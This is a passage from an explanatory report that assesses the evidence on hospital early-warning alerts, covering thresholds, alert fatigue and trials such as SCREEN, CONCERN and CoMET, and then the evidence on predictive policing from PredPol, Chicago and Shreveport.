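Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside hospitals on whether false alarms lead to deaths. About three in four US tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties in areas with different recent false-alarm rates. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

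Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although they didn't know their county's rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US and found no such link. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. Surveys depend on what people say they do, and areas with more false alarms may have more deaths for other reasons. The effect could be real, but its size is uncertain.

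People's tolerance of tornado warnings is also a poor guide to how hospital staff will tolerate alarms, because a household may hear a few warnings a year, while an intensive care nurse hears hundreds of alarms a shift. A more useful study is Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), in which participants decided whether to treat roads before a possible freeze. Small reductions in false alarms made little difference, but giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their trust in the advice. A sepsis alert could likewise give the patient's estimated risk, provided the hospital has checked that these estimates are well calibrated.

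### Fitting alerts to staff time

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, argue that a threshold should also depend on how many patients staff can see and how often they respond. In their example, a system ranks 100 people perfectly by risk, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If these people were patients on a ward, staff would try to see 60% of those flagged and 10% of the others. Flagging the top 40 patients would lead to 30 visits. If staff had time for 40 visits, they should flag 60 patients to use all of that time. If they had time for only 10 visits and chose at random among those waiting, they should flag 30, so that lower-risk patients took fewer places from higher-risk ones.

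In this example, leaving staff time unused would be the worse of the two mistakes, though few wards have time to spare. With time for 40 visits, flagging 60 patients instead of 40 raises the expected number of true cases seen from 21 to 26. With time for 10, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1.

In Chan and colleagues' simulation, based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, staff reached up to 40% fewer true cases with commonly used thresholds than with the best one. They sometimes reached more true cases with a model that had an AUROC of 0.806 than with one that had 0.826, because a hospital uses only part of a model's range of thresholds. The simulation counts only the true cases that staff reach, so a false alarm affects the result only when staff respond to it instead of a true case. A hospital that gives antibiotics after an alert also has to count the harm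 to patients without sepsis.

### What redesigning alerts has achieved

Unlike muting alerts, changing what triggers them can make them more accurate as well as less frequent. Under the usual adult criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response, a pulse above 90 is abnormal, but such a pulse is common in healthy women giving birth. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, in *2024 SMFM Global Congress Abstracts* (2025), describe a New York hospital group's trial of modified criteria with a pulse threshold of 120. The share of deliveries with at least one sepsis alert fell from 7.5% (3,695 of 48,971) to 1.9% (923 of 48,471).

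Clinicians reviewed the records of women diagnosed with sepsis and found that every one had triggered an alert before sepsis began. This is a very good result for such a simple change, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the summary doesn't give the number of sepsis cases. If there were only 30, the new criteria could still miss up to about 10% of cases. The review would also have missed undiagnosed cases. The researchers didn't report whether women recovered better or nurses responded faster.

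*Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* describes another maternity unit, where the system at first produced up to 30 alerts a day, mostly from faulty readings when women were moving or pushing. The team changed the criteria and added time delays so that a brief abnormal reading wouldn't trigger an alert. Even so, nurses answered 68% of alerts by recording that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. Those alerts gave staff no new information, but the team accepted some duplication because it regarded the system as a safety net.

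Sometimes the routine around the alert is at fault. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that sepsis alerts in a Michigan children's intensive care unit appeared more than twice as often as staff wanted. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of them. Others kept returning because a nurse hadn't filled in the follow-up form the way the software required, a problem that a better prediction model would not have fixed.

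Hospitals might also improve alerts by handling those from the first hours after arrival differently. When Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second model silently, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours after arrival crossed the threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. Emergency staff are already examining patients then, so a hospital could put early alerts on a shared list instead of interrupting someone for each one. Switching them off would be riskier, because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen flagged patients at the bedside or discussing them at a team meeting.

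## Testing whether the alerts improve outcomes

A hospital can have an accurate model, a sensible threshold and an agreed response and still not know whether the alerts will improve its patients' outcomes. An alert helps only if it arrives before staff notice the problem, someone responds, and the earlier response works better than a later one would have. In the INFANT trial of fetal monitoring, for example, most of the red alerts that an expert checked were valid, but the alerts did not improve outcomes for the babies.

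The losses at each step compound. The invented hospital's system flagged 12 of 50 patients before staff suspected anything. Suppose the event is sepsis and 20% of patients with it die, nurses act on half the alerts, and earlier treatment prevents a quarter of the deaths. The system prevents 12 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 30 of those 1,000 would otherwise have died of any cause, that is a 1% reduction, and a trial would need about ten million patients to have a good chance of detecting it. A score that predicts every kind of deterioration could prevent more deaths. Even so, other explanations deserve a close look when a study reports that alerts cut deaths across a hospital by a third.

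Some study designs rule out other explanations much better than others. The weakest compares patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts didn't. Comparing a hospital before and after it switched the alerts on is somewhat better, and comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold is better still. A randomised trial is the most reliable, though even a trial can mislead.

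### Prompt and slow responders

TREWS is a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

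All of these patients had alerts, so the study only compares fast responses with slow ones. How fast staff respond depends partly on the patient, which could produce a gap in death rates even if the alerts did nothing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged patients, half have straightforward sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half have sepsis on top of other serious illnesses, and 25% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in straightforward cases but only 40% in complicated ones, where the abnormal readings could have several causes. The death rate is then 15% after a prompt response and 21% otherwise, a larger gap than the one Adams and colleagues found.

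Their adjustment would remove much of a gap like that, but it can't account for unrecorded factors, such as how ill a patient looked. Wards with enough staff to answer alerts quickly may also give better care in general.

Timing can also bias comparisons between patients who got a prompt response to an alert and those who didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on DeepCARS, a Korean system that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 flagged patients within 24 hours and did not do so for the other 1,497. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stops two hours after the alert had only two hours to get a response, so early arrests tend to fall in the second group. Statisticians call this *immortal time bias*, because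 patients in the first group must have gone without an arrest long enough for staff to respond. There were about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second, so a handful of early ones could account for much of the difference.

### Before and after

Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the death rate after the launch was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Unlike the TREWS study, this one includes a period without alerts. However, the researchers had only about five months of data after the launch, and anything else that changed in those months could have affected deaths.

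The alerts could also have led doctors to diagnose sepsis in more people with mild infections. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis would then have fallen even if the alerts saved no one, just as overdiagnosis raises cancer survival rates.

The newest large study of this kind covers the 11 New Jersey hospitals described in the first section. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that they include two large academic hospitals, six community teaching hospitals and three without teaching programmes. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index. The share of high-risk stays with a visit from the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so the alerts changed what staff did. Transfers to intensive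 care did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% before the researchers' adjustment and 18% after it, so part of the fall came from a change in the patients. The 18% reduction is still surprisingly large. It means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while about 12 more stays per 100 included a team visit. If the extra visits were responsible for the whole reduction, about one in four saved a life. Faster visits and more attentive nurses may have helped too, but some of the improvement probably had other causes.

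The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm". Another hospital that bought the same software without adopting the other measures would have little reason to expect the same result.

Before-and-after studies are more convincing when hospitals start at different times, because a single outside event is less likely to explain the change. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals that introduced DeepCARS in turn. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths by 15%. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the staggered launch of an alert system at 19 hospitals in Northern California,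 where nurses working off site reviewed each alert before contacting the ward. They compared flagged patients with patients whose scores would have set off an alert at hospitals that had not yet started. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, give reason for caution about all of these results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of such alerts, seven of which found better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and two found signs of harm in some patients.

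### Patients on either side of the threshold

Stanford Hospital also used the Epic Deterioration Index, on four general wards. When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, the system alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this threshold as a natural experiment, in what is called a *regression discontinuity* design. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is hardly sicker than one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first sets off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65 and nothing else does, the alert is the likely cause.

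Of 9,938 patients, about 950 had a peak score within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. The researchers measured the share of these patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the alert lowered that share by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Age and other illnesses didn't change abruptly at the threshold, and neither did outcomes among similar patients whose scores staff couldn't see. This is fairly good evidence that the alerts changed what happened on the wards.

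Fewer rapid response calls and intensive care transfers are weaker evidence that patients were healthier, because staff decide when to make them. If an alert has already brought the doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less need to call anyone else. Fewer rapid response calls counted as success at Stanford, but the system at RWJBarnabas was supposed to work by increasing them. Deaths are harder to misread, but the estimate here was 0.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher, which is too wide to show whether deaths fell or rose.

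The result also depends on how many patients the analysis includes. When Gallo and colleagues included patients with scores more than nine points from the threshold, the interval included the possibility of no effect. The alert might also affect the peak score itself, because staff who respond take new readings that feed into the model. The researchers checked for a sign of this, an unusual number of patients on one side of the threshold of 65, and found none.

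Even a perfect study of this type applies only to patients near the alert threshold, and staff may notice much sicker patients without an alert. But a hospital can run one far more cheaply than a trial, using data it already collects, and could repeat it after moving the threshold.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, even in ways that nobody records. The six trials in the table compare alerts or a risk display with care in which staff saw neither.

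| Trial | Size | What staff received | Main result, with and without | Relative effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature infants, 2011 | About 3,000 infants | A display of sepsis risk | Deaths: 8.1% and 10.2% | 0.78 (0.61 to 0.99) |
| Kidney injury, 2021 | 6,030 patients | An alert in the patient's record | Worsening injury, dialysis or death: 21.3% and 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
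| Electrocardiogram, 2024 | 15,965 patients | A report and warning messages to doctors | Deaths within 90 days: 3.6% and 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| SCREEN, 2024 | 60,055 patients | A sepsis alert that staff were expected to acknowledge | Deaths in hospital within 90 days: 3.2% and 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), adjusted |
| CONCERN, 2025 | 60,893 hospital stays | A coloured icon on the patient list | Deaths as the first bad event: 0.55% and 0.95% | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78), adjusted |
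| CoMET, 2026 | 10,422 hospital visits | A display of deterioration risk | Hours free of serious deterioration: no significant difference | Not significant |

#### Heart-rate monitoring of premature infants

Babies born weighing less than 1,500 grams often develop sepsis. Beforehand, their heart rate tends to vary less and slow down briefly. Randall Moorman and colleagues (2011) tested a monitor that uses these patterns to estimate sepsis risk. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* explains that staff saw only the changing number, with no alarm, threshold or required action. This display prevented about one death for every 48 babies. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that deaths after an infection, which a sepsis monitor ought to help prevent, fell from 19.6% to 11.8%.

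The trial's main planned outcome was the number of days a baby was alive and off a ventilator. The improvement was small and could have been due to chance, and the confidence interval for deaths only just excludes no effect. Still, researchers assigned each baby individually and deaths are hard to miscount, so the trial is some of the best evidence that a risk score can save lives.

#### Kidney-injury alerts

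*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts at six hospitals affiliated with Yale. The alerts use a rise in a waste product in the blood to detect kidney injury that has already begun but that doctors often overlook at that stage. Staff ordered a few more tests and recorded the injury more often, but patients did no better.

Physician's Weekly reports that 15.6% of patients with an alert died at the two non-teaching hospitals, compared with 8.6% of those without. The difference could be due to chance, since researchers who divide patients into subgroups will sometimes find a large difference in one of them, but it is too large to ignore. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), F. Perry Wilson wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or been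 distracted, but said, "We don't have one clear culprit".

Later evidence suggests that these alerts do affect treatment. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts, but patients had more dialysis and deaths were no less common.

#### Electrocardiogram alerts

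*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram and warns the doctor when it is high. With the alerts, about seven fewer patients per 1,000 died within 90 days. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk recordings. These patients also received more intensive care, which plausibly explains why fewer of them died.

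One secondary result is too large to take at face value. In the high-risk group, 0.2% of patients with alerts died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of those without, a reduction of more than 90%. The interval for this effect ranges from 44% to 99%, which indicates very few deaths. The software also works only when someone has ordered an electrocardiogram, so the trial is less informative about systems that score everyone continuously.

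#### SCREEN

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested sepsis alerts on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The alerts were hidden on all wards at first, and every two months the researchers made them visible on another five randomly chosen wards, until every ward had them. This *stepped-wedge* design lets a hospital group introduce a system everywhere and still randomise the order. Its drawback is that patients with alerts are, on average, treated later in the trial than patients without.

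In SCREEN, the alert group was treated later in the COVID-19 pandemic than the comparison group. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials. More patients in the alert group also had weakened immune systems. The crude death rates were almost identical, and the 15% reduction appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods.

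An adjustment in that direction is reasonable, because if sicker patients died no more often, something may have protected them. But the size of the adjustment depends on a statistical model of how death rates would have changed without alerts, and by the last period every ward had them. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died there counted as a survivor.

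If the adjusted estimates are right, alerts prevented about 165 deaths among 29,442 patients, but also led to about 210 more patients starting dialysis, 57 more emergency calls for a cardiac arrest or similar crisis, and 43 more *Clostridioides difficile* gut infections, which often follow antibiotics. After an alert, staff were twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. Overall, the benefits would outweigh the harms, but the reduction in deaths is uncertain.

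#### CONCERN

A worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require and writes more notes, sometimes before the patient's pulse or blood pressure has changed. CONCERN detects this extra activity in the record and shows a green, yellow or red icon, updated every hour, beside the patient's name. It deliberately uses the staff suspicions that the earlier section on label leakage treated as a flaw in a model's data, to tell doctors what the nurse at the bedside already suspects. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and opinions.

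*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the northeastern US to show the icon or not. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in 2025. With the icon, the hazard of death (the rate at which patients died at any given point in their stay) was 36% lower, and the average stay was 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, which the researchers interpret as doctors rescuing patients earlier.

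Part of the fall in deaths may come from how the researchers counted them. Each patient's follow-up ended at the first bad event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. At the usual-care group's adjusted rates, the icon group would have had about 280 deaths as a first event instead of 181, and about 400 unplanned transfers instead of 505. That is about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers. The counting method would explain the whole fall only if nearly all of those extra transferred patients died, which is very unlikely. If a quarter of them died, it would explain about a quarter of the fall.

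The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any outcome occurred. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders with dying patients, those patients would have dropped out of the icon group, making its death rate look lower. Patients also often moved between units with and without the icon. The usual-care group had 12 of the 21 intensive care units, where deaths are most common, and although the analysis adjusted for intensive care, such adjustments are never perfect. CONCERN probably helped, though by less than 36%.

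#### CoMET

CoMET calculates a patient's risk of deterioration every 15 minutes from heart and breathing signals, blood results and vital signs. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The researchers randomly chose which rooms would show the score and changed the selection every two months. The trial's plan, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), recommended but didn't require that nurses examine a patient whose score rose by two or more within three hours. A nurse would see such a rise about once every three shifts, so alert fatigue probably doesn't explain the result.

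The display made no difference to the main outcome, which was the time free of serious events such as death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and the analysis stopped following patients when they moved. Keim-Malpass and colleagues found that sicker patients tended to move to beds with the display. If those patients left the comparison group before they deteriorated, that group would look healthier than it was, which could hide a benefit. The moves also suggest that clinicians found the display useful, though tools that clinicians find useful don't always improve outcomes.

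### Why the results differ

#### A required response or a passive display

The trials don't clearly support the conclusion, easily drawn from CoMET, that staff need instructions as well as a score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describe CoMET as a failure of a "passive visual display", but CONCERN and the infant monitor were also passive displays, and both trials reported fewer deaths. CoMET staff also had more guidance than staff in the other two trials, since research coordinators joined ward rounds to discuss the scores.

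Of the six trials, SCREEN had the firmest expectations for how staff should respond to alerts. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff were trained and expected to acknowledge and document each alert. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged alerts for slightly under three quarters of flagged patients, and the trial's results were the most clearly mixed of the six. Requiring a response ensures that staff do more, which helps patients who need treatment but is bad for those who don't.

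None of the six trials randomly compared a required response with an optional one, so differences in their results could easily have other causes. SEPTIC, a trial listed by Veeva, comes closer to testing this by randomly assigning emergency patients to four groups, in which sepsis alerts go to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither.

#### Staffing

Staffing may matter more. A nurse in newborn intensive care has a doctor close by and far fewer patients than a nurse on an adult ward, so she can act on a rising score within minutes. The higher death rate with kidney alerts occurred at hospitals without trainee doctors, who often do the bedside checks at night. In the successful before-and-after studies at RWJBarnabas and in Northern California, alerts went to a rapid response team or to nurses whose job was to review them.

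There is also evidence against this explanation. Rossetti and colleagues found a benefit from CONCERN even though they ran it between 2020 and 2022, when they say hospitals were poorly staffed. Three of the RWJBarnabas hospitals had no teaching programme. A hospital without a dedicated response team should still be wary of results from a hospital that has one, but no trial discussed here has tested how much the team contributes.

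#### What the score tells staff

The results may differ mainly because some alerts give staff new information they can act on and others don't. The infant monitor detects patterns that nobody can see on an ordinary screen. They point to one likely problem, sepsis, which doctors can test for and treat. CONCERN gives doctors information that only the nurse had. By contrast, a qSOFA alert repeats three signs already in the patient's chart, and a kidney alert reports a blood result for a condition that has no specific treatment.

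CoMET fits only in part. Moorman helped develop both CoMET and the infant monitor, and both use patterns hidden in the heartbeat. But adults on a heart ward deteriorate for many reasons, including bleeding, infection and fluid in the lungs. A rising score doesn't identify the cause, so the nurse still has to work it out.

A second trial of kidney alerts, described in The Hospitalist, supports the idea that an alert should point to an action. It included more than 5,000 patients who had a kidney injury and were taking a drug that might make it worse. Alerts about the drug led doctors to stop it more often, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. As with the deaths in the earlier trial, a result in a single subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a counterexample. It led to a specific action and less low blood pressure, but patients recovered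 no better.

#### Chance

Some of the disagreement between the trials may be due to chance. A true reduction in deaths of about 20% would fit the results for the infant monitor, the electrocardiogram alerts and SCREEN, and CONCERN's confidence interval only narrowly excludes it. With a few more deaths in the alert group, the infant and electrocardiogram trials could each have missed statistical significance. Trials that only just reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because with less luck they would have counted as negative.

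The kidney trial's overall result rules out more than a 7% improvement in its main outcome, and chance is a poor explanation for that result. Chance can't explain CONCERN's result either, so any doubts about CONCERN are about how the researchers counted deaths.

#### A trial under way in Korea

The VITAL-MD trial is testing DeepCARS at four Korean university hospitals that switched it on in random order. Kim and colleagues finished recruiting in March 2026 and expect results in 2027. DeepCARS replaces the hospitals' existing, simpler warning scores, so the trial will show whether it improves on them. Staff don't have to respond to an alert. VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, employs some of the researchers.

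The trial has only four hospitals, so an unrelated change at one of them could distort the result. The researchers planned it to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among flagged patients, about twice the 21% fall among all patients in the three-hospital Korean study, so it could miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Cardiac arrests are also an awkward main outcome because the plan lists recommending a do-not-resuscitate order as a possible response to an alert. If more dying patients have such orders, recorded arrests could fall without anyone living longer. The trial will also count deaths from any cause, which will be a better measure of whether the alerts help patients.

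## Judging predictions about crime

Police forces, like hospitals, buy warning systems so they can act before anyone comes to harm. A hospital uses an alert to help the flagged patient, but police may use one to stop the flagged person from harming someone else.

Some systems predict where crime is likely, such as the streets where a burglary is most likely tonight. Others predict who is likely to be involved, such as the men most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The two kinds should be judged separately, because a wrong forecast about a street may waste twenty minutes of an officer's time, while a wrong forecast about a person can bring police to his door for months.

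### How forecasts of places work

The best-documented method is the one behind PredPol, a US product later renamed Geolitica. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how it works. The software takes the date, time, address and type of every relevant crime reported in the past 365 days, and nothing about individuals. It divides the map into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in each:

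rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in that square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's usual rate. The rest is a temporary increase after each crime, because burglars often return to the same street. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary the rate triples to 0.03. A week later it is 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to normal.

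The software ranks the squares every morning and puts the top 20 for each shift on a map. In Los Angeles, officers got a printed copy at the start of the shift and spent their spare time in the squares, doing whatever they thought best. The average visit lasted 20 minutes.

### How forecasts of people work

Predictions about a person usually start from his police records. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people thought likely to be involved in gun violence. The first version counted a person's links to homicide victims. He had a link if he had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. Later versions used age, past arrests and whether the person had already been shot, and gave almost 400,000 people a score of up to 500.

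The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for being arrested, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being suspects. Analysts then chose targets from the people with the highest scores.

Police responses varied more than the scoring did. Chicago police sent the names of people flagged by the scoring to local commanders with little guidance. Officers visited some of these people, offered them social services and warned them of heavier penalties for any further crime. In Pasco, deputies went to people's homes repeatedly.

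### Why arrests and reports are poor labels

A model of crime can learn only from what the police recorded. An arrest depends on what a person did and on whether an officer was there to see it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom use illegal drugs. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 30 of its users in a year, but arrest 10 in the second. A model trained on arrests will predict a risk of 3% in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second, though drug use is the same in both. Running the model silently, without acting on its predictions, wouldn't expose the mistake, because next year's arrests would match the predictions and the model would look well calibrated. If police respond to the predictions by sending more officers to the first neighbourhood, the gap in recorded arrests will widen.

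Reports from victims depend less on patrols, but they miss many crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a US government survey in which 41% of victims of violent crime said they had told the police. White victims were less likely to report than Black or Hispanic victims, so the same amount of violence can produce more reports in some areas than in others.

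The problem is smaller for some crimes. Victims usually report a stolen car because their insurers require it, whereas police record drug possession mainly when they go looking for it. Shootings are recorded even more reliably, since most people with gunshot wounds end up in hospital. Sara Heller and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago records to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average resident. The model still used arrests as inputs, but the researchers found that it didn't overestimate the risk for Black men on average.

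### The case for concentrating patrols

Supporters of place forecasts start from the fact that crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) argues that careful, transparent place forecasting is a natural extension of *hot spots policing*, in which police concentrate patrols where crime is most common.

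The evidence for hot spots policing is better than the evidence for most hospital alerts. In one Philadelphia trial, researchers ranked the city's worst spots by three years of crime and randomly chose 60 for foot patrols, with another 60 for comparison. According to Mohler and colleagues, the patrolled spots had 23% less crime. A 2019 review by Anthony Braga and colleagues covered 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed a worthwhile reduction in crime. Crime seldom moved to nearby streets, which more often benefited too.

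The effect depends on how much officers do and what they do. The Philadelphia patrols lasted 16 hours a day, five days a week, which few forces could keep up. The city later tried three approaches at 60 violent hot spots, with 21 more as controls. *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (2015) reports that neither foot patrol nor an attempt to fix underlying problems significantly reduced violent crime. The third approach, focusing on known repeat offenders, cut it by about 40%. Human analysts chose those offenders, so the result supports focusing on particular people but not using software to select them.

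The Philadelphia researchers found their hot spots without a forecast, by adding up past crimes, which any police department can do with a spreadsheet. Predictive software is worth buying only if it finds better places to patrol than this method does, and if patrols there prevent more crime.

### What software adds to a map of past crime

#### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared the software with experienced crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Each day the software and an analyst chose boxes independently, with the same number for each. The Kent analyst relied on where known offenders lived and worked, while the Los Angeles analysts followed recent crimes. The table gives results from silent running. The last column is for a simple map of the past week's crimes, which the researchers checked later.

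| Police area | Share of land in boxes | Crimes in software's boxes | Crimes in analyst's boxes | Crimes in boxes from past week's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The software clearly beat the analysts, but its 46 hits in Southwest Los Angeles came from about 4,700 boxes. Roughly 99 in 100 boxes had no reported crime of the right type.

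A week's crimes are also a weak comparison for software that uses a year's. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. The software was therefore mostly identifying places where crime is usually high. A map of the whole year's crimes would show those places too, but the trial didn't include one.

To test whether the forecasts reduced crime, the researchers ran a field trial over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day they chose at random whether officers got the software's map or an analyst's. The maps looked identical, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

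The 7.4% is an estimate of how much crime fell compared with having no patrols in the boxes, not the difference between software days and analyst days. To get it, the researchers compared software days when officers spent more time in the boxes with software days when they spent less. But officers had time for the boxes only when they weren't answering calls, so quiet days would have had more patrolling and less crime even if the patrols did nothing. The link between patrol time and crime was about half as strong on analyst days, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

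Because days were randomly assigned to the software or the analyst, their crime counts can be compared directly. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 without it. The published counts for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts. With so few days, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of a few per cent, so it doesn't settle whether the software prevented more crime than the analysts did. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

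#### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own model in 2012. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, describes how the model used past property crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Maps showed squares above 40% in orange and those above 60% in red. The experiment matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the maps and money for overtime patrols. The other three spent overtime on ordinary clusters of recent crime. A buyer needs this kind of comparison because both groups had extra patrols and only the maps were supposed to differ.

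Crime fell no more in the districts with forecasts than in the control districts. With six districts and few crimes in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The districts also didn't follow the plan. The monthly meetings to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by 35% compared with their controls, but the gain didn't last. The early fall may have come from the work of dedicated officers in those two districts rather than from the forecasts. These officers stopped people for minor violations, asked about local burglaries and searched those with warrants or serious records.

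RAND notes that the predicted hot spots changed so little that the police needed to rerun the model only once a month. The maps might help officers new to an area, but the researchers doubted that a department with a conventional map also needs a predictive one.

A larger trial in Philadelphia, by Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), compared different uses of forecasts across 20 police districts. Marked cars sent to the predicted squares were associated with 31% less property crime there. The squares were so small, and crimes in them so rare, that the difference could have been due to chance.

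#### Plainfield

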